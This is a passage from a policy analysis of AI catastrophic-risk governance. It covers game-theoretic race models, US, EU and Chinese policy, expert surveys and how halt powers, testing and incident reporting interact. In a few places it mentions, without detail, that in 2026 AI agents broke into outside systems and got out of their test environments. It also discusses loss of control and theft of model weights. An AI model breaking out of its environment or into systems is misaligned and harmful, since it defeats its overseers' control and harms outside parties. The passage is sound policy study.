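The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Information about teams' capabilities generally raises the risk. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and when everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts its precautions if it sees that the runner-up is close. But public information can be safer than private information if enmity is low and skill counts for little. If skill counts for a lot and teams know only their own capability, adding teams can lower the risk, because a weak team is less likely to win.

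The model is greatly simplified. Each team chooses once and cannot react to the others, and no government sets a minimum level of safety. Only the winner's precautions matter, whereas in 2026 agents from more than one company broke into outside systems. The model also measures enmity, *e*, relative to how bad a disaster would be, so leaders who came to think a disaster much worse would have a lower *e* and take more care. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, merging projects and making agreements that let teams leave the race, all of which need political will.

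### What later models changed

The result on information has held up least well. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that information about rivals can reduce the danger, because states that discover they are far apart compete less, but can also increase it if states discover that the race is close. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning.

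*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time in response to each other, while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk may grow with the gap. The firms race when this risk is low, but when it is high the stable outcome is pacing, in which a leader that gets far enough ahead of safety pauses until safety or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, and which one occurs depends partly on the firms' expectations.

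In this model, secrecy is harmful because a firm that can hide new capabilities until release can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive. The model seems closer to the real situation than a single simultaneous choice, since developers and states do watch and respond to each other. *Racing to Ruin* models firms that, when risk is high, would stop only if their rivals stopped. If they can't reliably see whether a rival has stopped, they end up in a war of attrition.

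Research is less settled on whether fear of the disaster restrains anyone. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the size of the disaster doesn't affect the decision to wait or deploy, because it harms every player equally and so cancels out when a player compares the two options. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states and finds that self-interest can favour a moratorium on superintelligence, depending on the gap between the states, the winner's advantage, the cost of an uncontrolled system and uncertainty about the technology. The effect of fear probably depends mainly on whether one side's restraint lowers the total risk. If the rival will deploy anyway, a government that holds back loses ground and gains little safety.

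*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories racing from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that outperforms human scientists in every field. They take 18 months when racing and would take 69 under a common limit on research. The common limit would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 75 to about 4 per cent, while requiring every laboratory to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety would reduce it to about 54 per cent. One laboratory that adopted the slower pace alone would achieve much less, because its rivals would slow only part of the way. September's White House accord sets no limit on speed, so in the model it does not slow the race.

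These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not predictions. The 75 per cent is the judgement of a group of forecasters, and Gan chose the strength of the competition so that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on research. With a starting risk of 25 per cent, competition for the prize accounts for about 44 per cent of the extra danger, down from 65.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players in a two-player race chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind made them more likely to choose the unsafe option. Unlike officials, the players had no advisers or voters, but the finding is consistent with a concern in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

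### Washington

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, when the order was less than 15 months old. He reported the revocation to Congress in a letter printed as *House Document 119-28* (White House, 2025). He acted because he disliked the policy, not because of new evidence about AI risk, and the law let him revoke the order on his own authority.

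Trump's next AI orders mostly concerned deregulation and the states' AI laws, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The June 2026 order was his first to have the federal government assess the security capabilities of advanced AI. Trump issued all of these orders, so a change of president cannot explain the shift. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) traces it to April, when Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model because of the model's hacking skills.

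The policy then grew weaker with each draft. According to Tom's Hardware, an early, unsigned version would have made the review mandatory. Trump cancelled the signing of a later version in May because he feared it would harm the American lead over China. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that industry figures and the investor David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had lobbied against the earlier text. Sacks called the cut from 90 days to 30 "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying releases. The government wanted protection from hacking, but not if it slowed the industry.

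September was a more direct test of this, because the industry's own leaders asked for restraint. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI capabilities development so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to back an international effort. Trump said the US was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). He has argued that excessive regulation could hurt growth and weaken the country against China (ABP Live, *AI Gets New Name*).

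Lobbying can't be the whole explanation, since the president refused something that several of the largest companies said they wanted. Their support committed them to little, though, as long as nobody had written a binding rule. Critics also suspected that government intervention would mainly protect the leading companies from competitors.

Institutions made some difference. The government's testing centre survived the 2025 revocation and two name changes, and California's law does not depend on the president's opinion. But American federal policy on catastrophic risk rests almost entirely on executive decisions. A successor could reverse the June order as quickly as Trump reversed Biden's, while a statute would be harder to undo.

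### Brussels

The EU's rules for high-risk AI were due to take effect in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus delayed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The European Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025. Standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies needed, and that summer dozens of European chief executives had asked for a two-year pause.

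Political will weakened here, for commercial as well as practical reasons. The law still shaped what happened, because the Commission could not postpone the duties by itself. The European Parliament and the member governments had to vote on the delay in public, and the duties remain in the law with a later start date.

The delay did not affect the duties for models with systemic risk, which matter most for catastrophic risk, and the Commission gained its power to enforce them on schedule. The EU kept this commitment under pressure from the market and from Washington. Fining an American developer during a trade dispute would be a harder test of its political will.

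### Beijing

In April 2025 President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that AI brings unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. The money has mostly gone to the opportunities, including a state AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) set up in January 2025. China has published no comparable budget for preventing an AI catastrophe, though it may have undisclosed spending. A draft AI law appeared in the government's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not in the plan for 2025.

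Chinese leaders can accept large economic losses to discipline technology companies. In 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market power, and a wider campaign reduced the value of Chinese technology shares by hundreds of billions of dollars. By 2023, with growth slowing, the leadership was seeking the same companies' support. The campaign concerned monopoly, data and the Party's authority, so it is not evidence that leaders would accept such losses to prevent an AI catastrophe. Of the three explanations, leaders' preferences fit China best, because no court or legislature can hold the leadership to what Xi told the Politburo.

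### The US–China dialogue

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the US announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump made his remark about brakes the next day.

No law required the new dialogue, and no institution had been running one. American and Chinese officials discussed AI risk in Geneva in May 2024, but they held no second round before President Biden left office. The new dialogue therefore depends on both leaders continuing to want it. It has demanded little of them so far, so it is more like signing a summit statement than committing a budget.

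It could still become useful. Barnett recommends that the two countries exchange information about where their large data centres are and what their unreleased models can do, partly to build the trust that a later agreement would need. Incident reports alone would not give a government the information it needs to set its own pace in response to a rival's.

Leaders may also find restraint harder the longer they wait. Barnett expects its visible downsides to grow as the economy, armed forces and daily life come to depend on AI, and as investors bet on continued progress. He considers society's dependence on AI difficult to reverse. AI companies will have more money for lobbying, and could use their own systems to influence public opinion. A war between the US and China would probably end the talks.

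### Does regime type matter?

Democracies might handle catastrophic risks better, since voters can punish leaders who let them come to harm and journalists can expose cover-ups. The best-known statistical support comes from natural disasters. Matthew Kahn's *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (2005) compared annual deaths in 73 countries from 1980 to 2002. Richer countries had about as many disasters as poorer ones but fewer deaths. Kahn estimated that a country of 100 million people would have 764 fewer deaths a year if its income per person rose from $2,000 to $14,000. Democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths.

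The effect of institutions is hard to separate from the effect of wealth, because countries with honest officials also tend to be rich. Voters do not reliably reward foresight. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation, although a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. Voters might likewise give a president no credit for preventing an AI catastrophe.

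Chernobyl is the usual example of the harm secrecy can do. Soviet designers had known since 1983 that inserting the control rods could briefly raise the reactor's power, but the operators on duty on 26 April 1986 did not know it. The reactor exploded when they tried to shut it down. Officials waited about 36 hours to evacuate the nearby town of Pripyat. Moscow announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish power plant had detected the fallout.

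The same state then moved very quickly, evacuating about 116,000 people that year and enclosing the wrecked reactor by November. People who think centralised governments would handle AI better have this kind of speed in mind. China's response to COVID-19 was similar. Police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor for warning colleagues about the disease, and three weeks later the government locked down the city of 11 million people. But New Zealand, a democracy, also locked down quickly, and the American government got two of Anthropic's models taken offline in a day.

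We can learn little about AI from the statistics or Chernobyl. Floods and earthquakes mostly kill the citizens of the government that prepared badly, while a copied model can kill people who have no vote in that government's country. Disasters also recur, so governments learn from them. Philip Keefer, Eric Neumayer and Thomas Plümper found in 2011 that earthquakes of similar strength kill fewer people in countries where earthquakes are common, presumably because those governments have more reason to enforce building codes. No government has had such practice with AI catastrophes. The US and China host most of the leading developers, and two countries are too few to separate the effect of regime type from that of their other differences.

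The point about concealment probably applies best to AI, though a company is usually the first to know of an AI accident. American developers disclosed the break-ins of 2026 even where no law required it. If a Chinese developer had a similar accident and officials wanted it kept quiet, outsiders might not find out. A centralised state's clearest advantage would be in imposing a long halt, which American companies could fight in court and in Congress. The state's leaders could also end the halt as abruptly as they began it, and nobody at home could make them explain why.

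## How do the criteria combine, and which matter most?

No study has ranked the seven features of governance by how much each lowers catastrophic risk. The closest is a survey by Uuk and colleagues (2024), who asked 76 experts which measures would reduce the systemic risks of general-purpose AI. They favoured incident reporting and outside audits. But the survey covered only measures that companies would take, and a later survey about laws had partly different results.

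### Expert rankings

Uuk and colleagues asked experts about 27 measures taken from earlier research. The experts specialised in AI safety or in one of four risks: disruption of critical infrastructure, harm to democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Depending on the risk, 70 to 91 per cent agreed that incident reports and the sharing of security information would be effective, and 62 to 87 per cent said the same of outside audits before release. For risk assessments before release, agreement was above 60 per cent for every risk. Experts chose these three measures most often when they put together their preferred combinations.

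The survey can't show how large any of these effects would be. If 91 per cent of experts think incident reports would help a little, and 40 per cent think another measure would halve the risk, the reports still rank first. The survey also covers discrimination and harm to democracy, which are mostly outside catastrophic risk. Experts' belief that audits work doesn't establish whether a particular government could get good ones. The survey predates the models that completed simulated network attacks in 2026 and the agents that got out of their test environments, so the same experts might now worry more about what happens inside the developer before release.

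For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) had 24 American experts rate 11 categories of law and policy over three rounds in January and February 2025. The experts were unenthusiastic about most of them. They thought the most promising were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. They rated mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on particular actors worst.

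The two surveys asked different questions, which may explain why they seem to contradict each other on audits. Uuk and colleagues asked whether audits would reduce risk if companies had them. Romanosky and colleagues asked whether laws of this kind were desirable and feasible, just as President Trump was revoking the main federal order on AI. Feasibility can change quickly, and Illinois made independent audits compulsory about a year and a half later. But the RAND experts had doubted federal action above all, and Congress has still not passed a comprehensive law. Both groups favoured finding dangers and reporting them, and that agreement deserves some weight because the questions were so different.

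A larger survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), rated risks instead of policies. In late 2025, 272 experts estimated how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, by 2030. They gave one estimate for business as usual and another for a world where companies and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts.

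The experts expected moderate effort to remove roughly half of the risk. Their average probability of catastrophe fell from 21.5 to 12 per cent for dangerous capabilities, from 21 to 12 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks, from 17 to 9 per cent for AI systems that pursue unintended goals, and from 17 to 7 per cent for competition between developers or states. But Saeri and colleagues did not define the efforts, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined quite different policies. The starting figures also look high beside those from forecasting tournaments, which put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01 to 0.35 per cent, though the tournaments used a much stricter definition of around 800 million deaths.

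*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios of AI development, judged that a safety-case regime would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 per cent. Under such a regime, outside assessors would estimate the risk from each company, and the government would cap it. The regime requires testing, information, binding rules and the power to stop a company, so the estimate does not show how much each contributes. Gan uses the figures only as inputs to a scenario.

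Other surveys from 2026 measured experts' concerns about AI. Most of the national security experts surveyed for the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for global AI leadership. Respondents to the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* listed regulatory capture among their main concerns, and almost 70 per cent expected frontier laboratories to be the most powerful non-state actors by 2035. If that happens, a regulator's independence will matter more than it does now and be harder to keep.

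### Features that need each other

Two features of governance are complements if each is worth more when a government also has the other. Testing and the authority to act on a bad result are an obvious example, but OpenAI has proposed a federal framework that would separate them. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the government's evaluator could not block a model, and the developer could release it anyway after a deadline. The proposal also covers how federal law would override state law in much more detail than how to measure danger, so Congress could remove state rules long before anyone had built the testing meant to replace them.

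A power to halt AI systems has the opposite weakness, since officials can't stop a danger they haven't heard about. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that incident reports help keep regulators able to enforce the Act. But the reporting duty depends on what counts as a serious incident, which is legally uncertain. A narrow reading of that term could therefore weaken the Commission's power to restrict a model in practice, even though the power would remain in law.

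Gan's paper analyzes how information and response depend on each other when two rival countries agree to pause frontier AI. Monitoring deters either country from secretly resuming only if the other would find out early enough to restart its own development before the cheater gained a decisive lead. In Gan's illustrative numbers, a country six months behind at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Because computing power keeps growing during the pause, the same country would need only 5.7 months two years into it.

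As that window shrinks, the countries have to spend more on monitoring to deter cheating, until the cost exceeds what either gains from the agreement. In the example, this happens after about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last almost 32 months. If it cost twice as much, the countries could not sustain an agreement at all. So the faster a government can respond, the less closely it has to monitor its rival. Gan assumes the payoffs and the leader's own response time, so the specific numbers of months mean little.

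### Features that can replace each other

A simple rule can partly make up for a lack of information. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* lists four ways to slow American developers and recommends starting with the easiest, a temporary mandatory pause on improving frontier models, including those used only inside companies. A state could enforce the pause by making companies use all their computing power to run existing models. Inspectors would have to check how companies used their chips, which is hard, but would not have to judge whether a half-trained model was dangerous. The pause would also stop harmless research, most of which a state with excellent testers could let continue.

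Insurance might partly replace fines. Trout (2024) proposes a mandatory scheme in which the government insures large developers against AI disasters and charges them premiums based on their risk. A careless developer would pay higher premiums every year, whether or not a disaster happened.

But the government could set a fair price only if it knew which developers were careless. To find out, it would need much the same testers and reports as a regulator, so the scheme is a better substitute for penalties than for testing and reporting. Trout also concedes that governments could not pay for an existential catastrophe any more than companies could. For the worst outcomes, the price would be a tax on risk with no real insurance behind it, though the tax might still be useful.

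Good company practice can substitute for state rules more directly, but only at the companies that have it. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute ranked Anthropic first in five of its six areas and OpenAI first in the sixth, risk assessment, for its broader tests and its work with outside testers. The three companies that failed overall were xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. If one careless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe, caution at Anthropic or OpenAI doesn't protect anyone from those three. A binding rule adds protection mainly at the weaker companies, so comparing states by their best-known developer would miss most of its value.

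### An invented example of two states

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that stopping a dangerous model takes three steps: someone detects the danger, the government learns of it, and the government stops the model. State A succeeds at each of the first two steps 90 per cent of the time but at the third only 10 per cent. State B succeeds at each step 60 per cent of the time.

All three steps have to work, so a state's chance of stopping a dangerous model is the product of its scores. For State A that is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.08, and for State B it is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.22. State B stops almost three times as many dangerous models, but a scorecard that averaged the scores would wrongly rank State A higher, at 0.63 against 0.60.

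The product also shows which feature matters most in each state. If State A made its detection perfect, its chance of success would rise only from 0.081 to 0.09. If it raised its chance of stopping a model from 0.1 to 0.2, its chance of success would double. State B would gain equally from improving any of the three steps.

All of this assumes that the steps are independent and that nobody else can prevent the harm. Neither assumption is quite true, and changing them can reverse the result.

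| What is assumed (all numbers invented) | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Independent steps, and only the state can act | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Developers also fix half of all dangers without the state | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Developers fix half of the dangers that officials know about but can't stop | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| The steps succeed and fail together as far as the scores allow | 0.10 | 0.60 |

In the second row, developers' own precautions work equally well in both states and don't depend on the government. They prevent enough harm to halve the difference between the states, but State B stays ahead.

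State A overtakes State B in the third row because it finds and reports more dangers, and developers voluntarily act on some of its reports. It is ahead whenever they fix more than about 23 per cent of the dangers that it can't force them to fix. The British institute works roughly this way, and OpenAI changed its safeguards after several of the institute's reports. Companies are more likely to volunteer for easy fixes, though. If the fix meant shelving a model for six months, the share could well fall below 23 per cent, and State B would be safer again.

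Steps can also depend on each other. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper about routes to catastrophe, allows multiplying separately estimated probabilities only if they are conditionally independent. Political will is a likely source of dependence. Suppose State B's leaders care about the danger 60 per cent of the time, and every step works when they care and none works when they don't. Each step then succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and so does the whole chain. State A's chain can't succeed more than 10 per cent of the time, however its steps depend on each other, because no chain works more often than its weakest step.

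Strengthening one feature can also weaken another. If State A gained real power to halt models, developers might report less to avoid being halted. Suppose its chance of stopping a dangerous model it knew about rose from 0.1 to 0.4. The chance that the government learned of a danger would have to fall from 0.9 to below 0.225 before State A was worse off. A moderate loss of candour would be worth accepting in this example. A government could limit the loss by having a separate body collect near-miss reports, as NASA does for American aviation.

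### How the priorities change with the route

The last chance to act is different for misuse, loss of control and theft, and a governance feature that works only after the last chance for one of these risks does little to reduce it.

| Route to catastrophe | Last good chance to act | Most useful features | Of little use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of a model on the developer's servers | Until an attacker has what he needs | Testing, reports of misuse, power to withdraw the model | Rules about training alone |
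| Misuse of a model anyone can download | Publication of the weights | Testing with a power to block publication | Any later order to the developer |
| Loss of control | Training and internal use | Reports from inside the company, power to halt training | Tests that begin just before release |
| Theft | Before a copy leaves the company | Laboratory security | Rules that only the developer obeys |

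The survey by Uuk and colleagues is most relevant to misuse, since an outside auditor can check whether a model helps with weapons. States also have the most alternatives for preventing misuse, such as controls on dangerous materials.

Most of the early evidence of a loss of control comes from the developer's staff and logs, so whistleblower protection and near-miss reports are more valuable for this risk than for misuse, where there are more alternatives outside the company. Even if officials had known about the agents' behaviour before the break-ins of 2026, they would still have needed a power that covered unreleased models.

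Theft of a model reduces the value of a state's other safeguards. As another invented example, suppose a country's rules prevent half of the harm a model would otherwise cause while its developer controls it, and none after a theft. If the chance of theft is 40 per cent and a thief would cause as much harm as an unregulated developer, the rules prevent only 30 per cent of the expected harm. Halving the chance of theft would raise that to 40 per cent without any change to the rules.

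A halt power can help prevent the theft of model weights if officials use it early enough. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, suggests that Congress could make companies secure their weights before they train more powerful models. He thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing American weights, though no theft of this kind is publicly confirmed. Under such a law, a company that put off the expensive security work would fall behind its rivals because it would not be allowed to train more powerful models.

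### How the priorities change with the state

A state that hosts frontier developers can use all seven features, so its weakest one deserves attention first. In the United States that is probably political will at the federal level, together with legal authority over training. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a forum essay, extends the point about political will to the whole world. It includes a guess that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk, which would be easy to check by asking them.

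Which features to pursue first also depends on what a legislature can pass. *GPS-Bench* (2026) simulates how companies, citizens and governments respond to proposed AI rules. In its scenarios for 2026 to 2030, consumer protections stay feasible after a shock such as a cyber incident, while frontier safety rules stay hard to pass. Wiblin is more hopeful after November's congressional elections. He counts at least 250 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the Senate, so overriding a presidential veto would take up to 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. He expects enough of them to support better security for model weights, and perhaps incident reporting, whistleblower protection and kill switches. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection would be more useful if a halt power passed too.

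A host state also has to consider what its rivals do. In Gan's model, a monthly ceiling on risk lowers the chance that the leading country causes a catastrophe, but if the follower keeps racing, it raises the chance that somebody does. The ceiling slows the leader late in the race, when both countries have very capable systems and the follower can catch up. Spreading the same delay over the whole period would reduce this problem. So the type of binding rule a leading state chooses matters, as well as how strict it is.

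Some states host large computing clusters but few or no leading developers. The United Arab Emirates, where OpenAI and its partners are building a very large data centre, is an example. Such a state's main assets are physical, so it can ask who is renting the chips, require protection for any model weights stored there, and cut the power. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave providers of computing infrastructure comparatively little responsibility for AI risks. That seems a mistake for this purpose, since a data centre is one of the few things in AI that officials can physically inspect.

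The AI Futures Project's Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China to avoid a race and later pause frontier AI, relies on each country regulating its own companies while the others verify what it is doing. According to Rodriguez and Cox, about 99 per cent of the relevant computing power sits in data centres large enough for countries to declare, and verification equipment would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new one. The people behind the plan give it a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. One of them still sees roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe if it does.

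A state that hosts clusters can do much less by itself, because developers can rent elsewhere. In November, American voters backed restrictions on data centres or rejected new ones in 44 of the 45 local and state votes with complete counts. But as Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* points out, construction will move to other states, or abroad if the whole country bans it. Developers can also improve models without new data centres. Such a state gains more from a rule shared with its neighbours and the developers' home government than from a strict rule of its own.

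Most countries host neither developers nor large clusters. They have little control over halt power and laboratory security, and they can't stop a training run in Texas, however strong their political will. They need warnings early enough to protect their hospitals, power grids and government websites. Australia's 84-day wait for news of the Medicare break-in shows how little they can count on such warnings now. A large market can also make sales conditional on safety duties, as the EU does, but a small country that tried this might lose access to the product.

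Technical skill is still worth funding in these states. Prabhakar and colleagues note that a government with its own computing power can support independent testing, while one that relies on imported hardware and foreign cloud companies is more limited. Japan has opened a public cluster with 6,128 advanced Nvidia chips, and Singapore has committed S$270 million (about US$200 million) to its national supercomputing centre and training. Either government could use some of this capacity to check a downloadable model before its hospitals or banks adopted it, though neither built these facilities to test frontier models.

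Smaller states can also pool their testers. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on managing the risks of automated AI research and on technical means of verifying agreements. A country that helped build the verification equipment would have a reason to take part in talks between the United States and China about using it.
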